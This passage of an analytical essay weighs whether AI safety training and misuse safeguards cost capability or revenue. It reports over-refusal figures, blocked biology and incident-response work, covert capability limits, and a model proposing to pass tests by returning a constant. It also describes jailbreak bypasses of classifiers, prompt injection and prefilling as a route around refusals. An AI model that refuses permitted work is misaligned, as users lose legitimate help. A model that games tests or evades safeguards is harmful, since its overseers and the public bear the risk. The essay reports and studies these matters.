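*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alters the safety update only when it would make reasoning worse. Suppose an update improves reasoning when its first number is positive and harms it when that number is negative. *SAVeR²* would leave $(3, 4)$ alone and change $(-3, 4)$ to $(0, 4)$. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* would change both to $(0, 4)$, which loses the improvement from the first update. If safety training sometimes makes models more capable, the rule in *SAVeR²* lets developers keep that benefit.

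They also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, and another model scores them on whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are harmless and consistent with each other, and whether the answer offers something useful. The training also includes mathematics, coding and general questions.

On a 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on five capability tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The capability average rose by about 1.4 points in a smaller version and half a point in a larger one. These changes in capability are too small to show much. One of the five tests has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises its score by 3.3 points. Training on mathematics and coding may also have hidden some of the damage from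 safety training, though that doesn't matter if a company only wants a good final product.

Sun and colleagues overstate their results when they claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7. When they trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

The method can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Across three tests, the original model refused 5% of them. Safety training raised this to 48%, and adding harmless examples to the training brought it down to 22%. When a model refuses a harmless request, the customer gets no help, but mathematics and coding scores don't measure this.

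### Training for good conduct

Most of these studies train a model to refuse. Developers can also train models to behave well in situations where refusing is rarely the right answer, and this has sometimes had better effects on capability.

One way to make a model safer is to put examples of good behaviour into the text it is first trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, about 1% of the text was synthetic stories, articles and papers in which AI systems face a temptation, such as avoiding shutdown, and choose the right action. In test scenarios with two possible actions, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced the figure only to 31%.

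Much of the benefit survived later training. When the researchers gave both models the same further training and a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the other model did so 9% of the time.

The model with the extra documents averaged 45% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only near the end of the first stage of training reduced the loss to two points. The researchers call this a minimal safety tax. They lacked the resources to train each model several times, so they don't know how much of the loss is due to chance. They also point out that other researchers had chosen the ordinary training text partly because models trained on it did well on some of these tests, so almost any addition might have lowered the scores.

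OpenAI's results are the strongest evidence for a negative alignment tax. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote training conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. In one, a manager wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for an important visitor and asks for a software update while most of the robots are working. The model earns a high score for suggesting a workaround or a small, reversible update instead of changing the whole fleet.

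The researchers continued training a model in two ways, using the same amount of computing for each. One version trained only on OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks. In the other, the conversations about good conduct replaced 5% of that mixture.

| Capability test | Standard training | With 5% good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
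| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% |

Chance would not easily explain the gains in science and software engineering, but those in mathematics and instruction following could be noise. The version with good-conduct training also did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health.

This comparison is more useful than a before-and-after test because it shows what the same computing would have achieved if used for something else. Askell and colleagues had argued that safety work can lose out even when it improves a product, if other work would improve it more. Here the safety training replaced ordinary training, and the model still scored higher. But the comparison covers only one alternative, and a different 5% might have raised the scores further.

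Practice at being honest may have helped the model write software by discouraging cheating. When a user asked for a better classifier and mentioned the tests it had to pass, the ordinary model suggested passing them by having the program return a constant score, while the model trained to be honest suggested building a real classifier. Discouraging cheating helps customers who want working software as well as people worried about AI systems that deceive their overseers.

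Jagadeesh and colleagues don't claim that rewarding good conduct made the model more capable. They present the capability results as evidence that the training didn't harm capabilities. They also trained a third version on the same conversations but rewarded it only for general helpfulness, and it didn't improve significantly on representative tests of alignment and health. This suggests that the reward for good conduct produced the alignment gains. But the main results for the third version don't cover mathematics or coding, so the conversations themselves might have caused the capability gains.

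The training also raised the refusal rate in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%. That is still a small share, but in an assistant with millions of users, the increase would disappoint many more people.

The steerability results were unusually good for customers. When researchers prompted both versions to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary version's average score on health and mental-health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the second version's fell only from 0.46 to 0.34. When prompted to act as a careful adviser, both improved by about the same amount. A hospital could therefore still steer the second version towards better advice, but someone trying to make it dangerous would have more trouble.

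### Searching for cheap methods

If the tax depends so much on the method, developers can look for methods with a low tax. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this search to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study that was part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run "automated alignment researchers" that read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour and used the result to plan the next attempt.

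The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination. For each, they had to improve the model on several safety tests at once. A separate evaluator tested general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, and rejected any method that clearly damaged one of them. On all ten problems, the agents' top method improved the model's score on a safety test they had never seen. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

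The capability check can miss quite large losses. Each test score has a margin of error, and a method failed only if the trained model's entire margin lay below the original model's. For example, if the original model scored 60% on a hypothetical 400-question test, the margin would be about five points either way, so the trained model could score nearly ten points lower and still pass. The check also can't show that a method made a model more capable, because a pass could mean a gain, a loss or no change.

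The search shows that some methods avoid a severe loss of capability, but it provides little evidence of how common they are. The agents tried about 150 methods for each problem and kept the best. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved results on all the safety tests. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so comparing them with the agents is unfair, but the findings suggest that a sensible first attempt at safety training often fails or reduces capability too much.

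The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If they remain effective on larger models, they could make it much cheaper to find safety methods that companies are willing to adopt. That would help the race to the top even if few of the methods brought the tax below zero.

### A geometric account of the tax

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why the tax varies. A language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and a capability, such as mathematics, to another. Training can move the model's representations only a limited distance, the budget $B$, before the model differs too much from the original.

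If $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions, the largest safety gain $\Delta_S$ that is possible with a capability change of $\Delta_C$ is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

Take a budget of 1. The developer gets the most safety by spending the whole budget in the safety direction, which gives a safety gain of 1 and changes capability by $\cos\alpha$. At an angle of 60°, capability rises by 0.5. The formula confirms this:

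$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.866 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.25} = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1$$

At 120° the safety gain is again 1, but capability falls by 0.5. A company with the first model improves its product by making it as safe as possible, while a company with the second has to choose between safety and capability.

Young defines a "tax rate" to measure the problem. With one capability, it is the square of the cosine:

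$$\tau = \cos^2\alpha$$

Squaring removes the minus sign, so the tax rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°.

| Angle | Tax rate | Capability change at greatest safety | Safety gain if capability stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The tax rate measures how closely safety and capability are connected, but the dispute over the race to the top is about whether improving safety also improves capability. A company that measured a rate of 0.25 couldn't tell from it whether safety training would make its product better or worse.

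The paper seems to confuse an angle of zero with an angle of 180°. It describes the trade-off at zero as "linear and unavoidable", and later says that safety gains there reduce capability by almost as much. But at zero the formula becomes $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together. The unavoidable trade-off is at 180°, where $\Delta_S = -\Delta_C$. Elsewhere Young does include a "negative tax" result, in which improving a capability also improves safety, so the theory allows for this case even though the tax rate doesn't show it.

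With the sign restored, the formula helps us think about the repairs. At 120°, a developer that holds capability fixed still gains 0.87 in safety. Gaining the remaining 0.13 would reduce capability by 0.5, which is worthwhile only if that last bit of safety prevents something terrible. At 60°, holding capability fixed would be a mistake, because the developer would give up 0.13 of safety and a 0.5 gain in capability.

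Young also predicts that part of the tax will shrink as models grow. Some capabilities overlap with safety only because a small network has to fit many unrelated features into limited space. If 40 such capabilities share a space of 4,096 dimensions, their combined tax rate should be about 40/4,096, or 1%, and doubling the dimensions should halve it. This fits Anthropic's early finding that the tax was larger for small models, though it doesn't explain why large models improved.

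Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves, and Young expects those to remain however large models get. Persuading people takes some of the same skills as manipulating them, and making a useful compound takes some of the same chemistry as making a dangerous one. If Young is right, some safety work will barely reduce the capability of larger models, but it will still reduce it noticeably in the areas where misuse worries people most.

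The same geometry applies when two safety goals conflict, as refusing harmful requests and following instructions did in Llama and Qwen. If the two goals are at right angles once capability is held fixed, training can give each about 71% of the improvement it could get alone, but only half if they are 120° apart.

Young ran no experiments and acknowledges that earlier results would fit many theories of this kind. The theory also assumes that safety is roughly one direction and that training changes the model only slightly. Because it describes average behaviour, it may underestimate how much capability a model loses when it is trained to resist a determined attacker. Researchers could test the theory by measuring the angles in a family of models before safety training, then checking which capabilities rise or fall afterwards.

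### From small open models to frontier products

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because outside researchers can retrain them and measure what changed. Companies rarely release versions of their best models from both before and after safety training.

The experiments on small models show how safety training can damage capability, but they are much less useful for estimating how much capability a frontier product has lost. Xie and colleagues trained a finished reasoning model on safety examples alone, for five passes. A large developer can mix safety examples with mathematics, coding and conversation, test the model during training, and stop if its reasoning gets worse. The 39-point loss is a reason to avoid the method Xie and colleagues used, but it doesn't mean that Claude, Gemini or Grok would score 39 points higher without safety training.

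Tests on small models could also mislead in the other direction, by missing harm from safety training. Small models can't yet do the long, complicated jobs for which companies buy frontier models, so researchers can't use them to measure any damage to that work. MMLU, which many of these studies use, is also a poor way to compare strong models. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, six models from four developers and one university-led team all scored between 83.6% and 87.8%. Two products could get the same MMLU score and differ greatly in how well they fix a large piece of software.

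OpenAI's study comes closest to a frontier developer's normal training. It used the company's own training mixture, and 16 of its 53 tests drew on real conversations with users. Scores on those 16 rose by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53, and 14 of the 16 improved. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, and a company has more reason to publish a safety method that improved its model than one that made it worse.

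I expect the first step of the race-to-the-top argument to hold for much of the training that makes models honest and careful, though the case depends heavily on one company's result. The better methods of training models to refuse requests cause only a small loss of capability, but results haven't shown that this training makes models more capable.

Benchmarks of a trained model also can't measure the drawbacks of safety work that doesn't change the model's weights. A safeguard classifier, for example, can delay or block an answer without lowering the model's mathematics score.

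## What misuse safeguards cost the product

Safeguard classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. Customers' tolerance for this depends partly on whether the safeguard protects them or somebody else.

### Who gets the protection

Developers often present resistance to prompt injection and resistance to jailbreaks as one quality, but the first mainly protects the customer and the second mainly protects outsiders.

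In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions: Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests about as often as the company's other recent models, but was its most robust model yet on an outside test of prompt injection. This suggests that refusing malicious requests and resisting prompt injection are separate properties, although refusal rates may already have had little room to rise.

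The announcement gives no success rate for prompt injection, so a buyer can't compare the claim with a rival's. TELUS Digital measured success rates in its tests on bank assistants, but in those tests the user attacked the model directly. Instructions hidden in documents may succeed more or less often.

The best published figures on blocking dangerous help come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers made about 198,000 attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from a guarded Claude model and found one serious bypass. Anthropic also had two outside organizations test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. These figures aren't comparable with the bank results, because the targets, attacks and definitions of success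 all differ.

Defences against prompt injection and misuse can share some engineering. A classifier can screen a document for hidden instructions much as it screens a chat for questions about weapons, but it has to learn to distinguish who is giving an instruction, whereas screening for weapons depends mostly on the content of the request. A classifier trained to recognize questions about nerve agents would let through a hidden instruction in a payslip to approve a loan, even though that instruction would be ordinary only if it came from someone like a bank manager. Customers who demand protection from prompt injection may therefore make jailbreak defences cheaper to build without giving anyone a reason to build them.

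### How the classifiers became cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's first version of the system. The researchers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content and used language models to generate examples of each. They then trained one classifier to check what the user sends and another to check the answer as the model writes it.

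The prototype was hard to jailbreak. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But it also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to sell.

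The researchers then expanded the list of permitted content, trained on more varied examples, adjusted the classifiers' blocking threshold and built them on a smaller model. A version covering only chemical weapons stopped 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to answer by 23.7%. The improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when it covered the prototype's wider list of weapons, so the 0.38-point increase was low partly because that version covered only chemical weapons.

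Training the model to refuse did much less than classifiers to stop determined attackers. On a sample of the testers' attacks, a Claude model without safety training failed about 16% of the time, and one with it about 14%. Adding both classifiers reduced the rate to 0.5%. Developers therefore had good reason to use classifiers, even though running them added to the cost of every request.

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tried to reduce that cost. The table compares four systems, with the computing cost of the older design set at 100. An attack is a serious bypass if it got answers to more than five of the target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

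| System | Computing cost | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

Reading the question and answer together made the system harder to fool but cost half as much again. The researchers recovered this by having a small classifier check everything and a larger one check only what looked suspicious. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the small one costs about a third of a unit and passes on about a tenth of the traffic. The average is then

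$$0.33 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.43$$

Newer models and more efficient software reduced the cost further.

The small classifier now accounted for most of the bill, so the researchers replaced it with a probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe reuses those numbers:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top \psi + b)$$

Here $\psi$ is the list of numbers, $w$ and $b$ are weights the probe has learned, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful. The researchers estimate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Because the probe adds almost no compute and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, average compute falls from 0.43 to roughly 0.055. If the older design added about 24% to the compute needed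 for an answer, as Sharma and colleagues' version did, the new one would add less than 1%.

The probe also makes different mistakes from the classifier, so combining their scores catches more attacks than either alone. However, the lowest bypass rate in the table is based on a single bypass. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four in the same number of attempts, so luck could explain some of the improvement. Expert testers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks (ones that work across most questions in a field) for the system with two classifiers.

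Other companies can use the same approach. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also runs a filter that needs little compute before a classifier that needs more, although its filter looks for sensitive topics, such as biology, rather than for jailbreaks. In the invented game with two labs, cutting the safeguard's cost led both to adopt it even though customer demand for it had not risen. These savings could have the same effect.

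### Counting the honest requests

Researchers can measure over-refusal by running a safeguard on ordinary traffic and counting what it blocks, or by testing it on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Sharma and colleagues did both, and also used chemistry exam questions. They then chose the settings that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms. A developer can always lower its refusal rate by catching fewer attacks, so the rate means little unless the developer also reports how well the safeguard resists attack.

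Anthropic's published figures fell steeply until early 2026, then rose with Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1.

| Safeguards | What Anthropic counted | Refused or diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% |
| Improved version, same weapons | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.7% |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points added |
| Probe and classifier, December 2025 | Requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% |
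| Fable 5, June 2026 | Sessions | Under 5% |

The last figure is Anthropic's estimate, reported in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A session can contain many requests, so the increase from 0.05% is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues exaggerate their improvement by comparing their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In their own comparison, the older design refused 0.073%, and two of their intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

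For one group of dangers, over-refusal fell while resistance to jailbreaks rose. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it had introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but warned that the costs might not stay reasonable as models became more capable. Four months later it released a model that it considered dangerous in more ways, and the safeguards became much more intrusive.

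Average false-alarm rates also hide differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false alarms was more noticeable on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. A chemist might have a question wrongly blocked every week, while a lawyer might use Claude for a year without this happening. The developer could lose most of its chemists while keeping nearly all its customers.

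### What Fable 5's customers put up with

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic told the user about the switch.

Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A wider margin frustrates more honest users, but an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier is still likely to reach only harmless material. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model.

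In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic chose to disappoint biologists so that everyone else could have the model sooner, accepting one kind of alignment tax, worse performance for some customers, to reduce another, delay.

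In August the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

With Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity safeguards then intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some of this drop came from Anthropic now allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier became more accurate.

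Comparing the two versions of the model gives a rare measurement of how much safeguards reduce a frontier product's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards lowered Fable's score by about five points, partly because a weaker model took over some of the tasks. Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3%, so a programmer could accept the interruptions and still have a better tool. For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific work. That gap is too small to distinguish from chance, and because the test is different, it doesn't show that the safeguards reduced performance less in the newer version.

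#### Thirty days of data

In a statement after the launch, Anthropic admitted that keeping Fable 5's usage data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". Forrester warned businesses that safety monitoring now meant governments might see their data.

The company released Opus 5 that summer without the requirement, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. With Fable 5.1 it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it had developed with more than 100 customers. Customers store the data on their own cloud infrastructure, automated checks look for misuse, and by default the customer's staff carry out any human review. This weakens Thompson's suspicion that Anthropic wanted the data for training, because Anthropic gives up possession of the data while the system keeps most of the safety benefit.

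Competition for business customers seems to have produced a better safeguard, one that protects the public with less loss of privacy. But until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so for some months customer pressure left Anthropic with less protection than it had said it needed.

#### The hidden limits

The angriest reaction was to the secret limits on Fable 5's help with building frontier language models, even though Anthropic estimated that they would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Stratechery quotes Anthropic as estimating that this traffic came from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Anthropic disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety testing.

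Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers accused Anthropic of sabotage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others.

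The share of traffic affected is a poor measure of this harm. A visible refusal wastes a minute, and the user can then try another model. But if a model may be secretly limited, a user who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the problem was too hard, the instructions were unclear or Anthropic had interfered. That makes the model harder to steer, even for people whose requests the limits never affected.

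Anthropic apologized the next day and switched to a visible handover to Opus 4.8. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust enough takes time (reproduced in Willison, 2026). A hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause few false alarms. Anthropic warned that false alarms might increase after the change, so customers could now see when the safeguard was triggered but might have more harmless requests refused.

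Customers and researchers can punish a safety measure that makes the product less trustworthy, but they learned about this one only because Anthropic disclosed it. A company that had said nothing might have avoided the backlash. That gives companies an incentive to stay quiet, which is a problem for an argument that relies on them being open about their safety work.

### The order that took it offline

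The US government issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough to keep the models available to everyone else. Public access returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

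Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that some, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic believed the bypass had reached only into the safety margin.

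Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Customers got the model back with this classifier after almost three weeks without it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible for any developer, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. The industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would consider how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could use it in an attack and how easily they could find it.

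The suspension helps the race-to-the-top argument in one respect. A misuse safeguard that customers disliked gained great commercial value, because a reported weakness in it had stopped sales. Business customers now have a reason to care about safeguards too, since a bank that builds its services on one model could lose access to it because of a jailbreak somewhere else. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

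But the government created that value, and did so clumsily. The order covered only Anthropic's two models, although other models could do the same things. If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the order penalized the company with unusually strong safeguards for reasons that had little to do with the quality of those safeguards. Other developers might conclude that they should strengthen their safeguards, or avoid telling the government how dangerous their models are.

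Strict safeguards can also send honest customers to other models. In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (2026), the critic Niels Provos describes what happened after an AI agent broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models blocked the work. It ran the open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines instead and finished in hours, without sending the attacker's data or any stolen credentials outside the company. GLM 5.2 is also cheaper, at $1.40 per million input tokens from its developer, compared with $10 for Fable 5.

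In that case the safeguards obstructed the victim of an attack, and a cheaper rival with fewer restrictions completed the work. Provos also asked an older GLM model to design yeast that makes caffeine, a harmless task that Anthropic's model had refused to discuss. GLM's answer mixed established methods with invented components and set a production target more than 100,000 times above published results. A biologist who trusted it could have wasted weeks. A developer whose model refuses too much can lose customers, but how many it loses depends on whether the alternative is any good.

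### Prefilling

Prefilling lets a customer write the start of a model's answer, which the model then continues. A company that wants every reply to begin in a certain format can write the beginning itself. Prefilling makes the model easier to steer, but people can also use it to get around trained refusals.

An OpenAI employee said in an online discussion that OpenAI had disabled prefilling for safety, even though it knew customers loved the control prefilling gave them. He urged Anthropic to do the same and thought all the major providers might disable it as part of a race to the top. But he worried that the longer some of them held out, the more likely it was that everyone would give up on the restriction.

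In the invented game with two labs, this safeguard has a negative $k$, because a lab that adopts it alone gives customers a reason to leave. OpenAI adopted it anyway, which shows that a company will sometimes accept a less attractive product for the sake of safety. The employee's worry about holdouts also makes sense, since the market would not reward OpenAI for its restraint.

Anthropic still allowed prefilling at that point. One of its employees replied that the company believed its constitutional classifiers could withstand prefilling. If that was right, building a better safeguard let Anthropic keep a feature that OpenAI had removed, which gave customers who valued prefilling a reason to choose Anthropic. Another participant doubted that removing prefilling improved safety enough to justify losing the feature.

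Anthropic has since restricted a related feature. From Fable 5.1 onwards, new accounts on its developer platform can no longer edit Claude's earlier messages in a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning. Anthropic says the restriction is meant to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's output. It expects the change to disrupt software for a small number of customers once it applies to everyone. This safety measure also protects Anthropic's competitive position. Neither company can remove prefilling from the market, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can write the start of its answer.

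## Do customers pay for safety?

Customers disliked that Fable 5 blocked requests and stored data, but the race-to-the-top argument depends only on them paying for the safety work they do like. Businesses, consumers and governments have all had chances to pay for it and have behaved quite differently from one another.

### Anthropic's growth

People usually cite Anthropic's success as evidence that businesses pay for safety. The figures below come from the filings for its stock-market launch in November 2026, as reported by Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

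| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion |

Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI with businesses by the summer of 2025, as measured by revenue from APIs, the interfaces through which other companies build products on a model. Kahn reports that Anthropic gave investors a figure of $3.1 billion for this revenue and OpenAI gave $2.9 billion. Anthropic's total revenue for the first half of that year was only $1.16 billion, so the $3.1 billion was probably a yearly rate or a forecast. The comparison also leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions.

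Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, has estimated how businesses divide their use of language models among developers. The last column comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), and the column before it comes from an earlier Menlo Ventures survey (2025).

| Developer | 2023 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% |
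| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 20% | 21% |

The July figures measure use and the December figures estimate spending, so small differences between them mean little. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the reliability of Menlo's numbers.

Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report a different ranking in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, based on a survey of executives at 100 large companies. They did the work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. They found that OpenAI received about 56% of spending on models, and that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models while 44% used Anthropic's.

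Each investor's survey put the company it had backed ahead. This could have happened without either firm manipulating its numbers, because their samples differed. Menlo, an Anthropic investor, counted startups. Wang and colleagues, at an OpenAI investor, left them out, including the coding startups that buy a lot of Claude. Both surveys found that Anthropic was gaining quickly.

The most direct evidence that safety helped Anthropic win customers comes from Salesforce, which sells business software. Nick Johnston, who runs its technology partnerships, told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure than its competitors'. This is what the race-to-the-top argument predicts, because a bank or a hospital has more to lose than most companies if a model leaks its records. But this is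 one partner's account of what its customers felt, and it doesn't include how much they spent as a result.

### Claude was also good at coding

Claude had a reputation for safety in 2025, but it also led most public programming tests. Tully and colleagues attribute Anthropic's rise to coding, where they estimate its share at 54% against OpenAI's 21%. Wang and colleagues credit Anthropic's most advanced models, and say executives who used them for software development and data analysis cited rapid gains in capability.

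The pattern is similar among individual customers. Kahn describes three that chose Claude and doesn't give safety as the reason for any of them. Figma, which makes design software, had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but it chose Claude for a tool that turns typed instructions into working prototypes because it found Claude's code "consistently impressive". Microsoft had used only OpenAI's models in its office assistant until it found that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Novo Nordisk, the drug company, built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes.

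Anthropic had commercial advantages too. Amazon, an investor in the company, offers Claude through the world's largest cloud-computing service. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Meanwhile, OpenAI was putting some of its effort into video and shopping.

Anthropic's founders can reply that this comparison separates safety from quality, when reliability is part of both. A coding model is better if it follows instructions and doesn't fake its test results, and OpenAI's experiment with good-conduct training suggests that one kind of training can produce both. That may explain some of Claude's lead, but Anthropic may also have had better programming data or used more computing to train on code.

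The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test. If businesses were mainly buying safety, Anthropic's sales shouldn't have suffered much when rivals' models improved. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then grew by only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. He says people disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions that Fable's data retention, a safety measure, put customers off, and that businesses may use less AI in summer.

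Growth of 47% in three months is still extraordinary, and one quarter of data isn't enough to separate these causes. But in Mowshowitz's view, customers responded to the quality of the models, and the safety measure they noticed reduced Anthropic's sales.

Anthropic's prospectus also suggests how much revenue misuse safeguards might cost. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Applied to nine months' revenue of $33.24 billion, that share would be roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion. Anthropic would lose some of that money with better enforcement, though some of these customers might have stayed and obeyed the rules.

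Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic was under great commercial pressure and that it made things "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). This is compatible with his claim that safety and sales sometimes go together, but it suggests that conflicts between them are not rare.

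### What business buyers say they want

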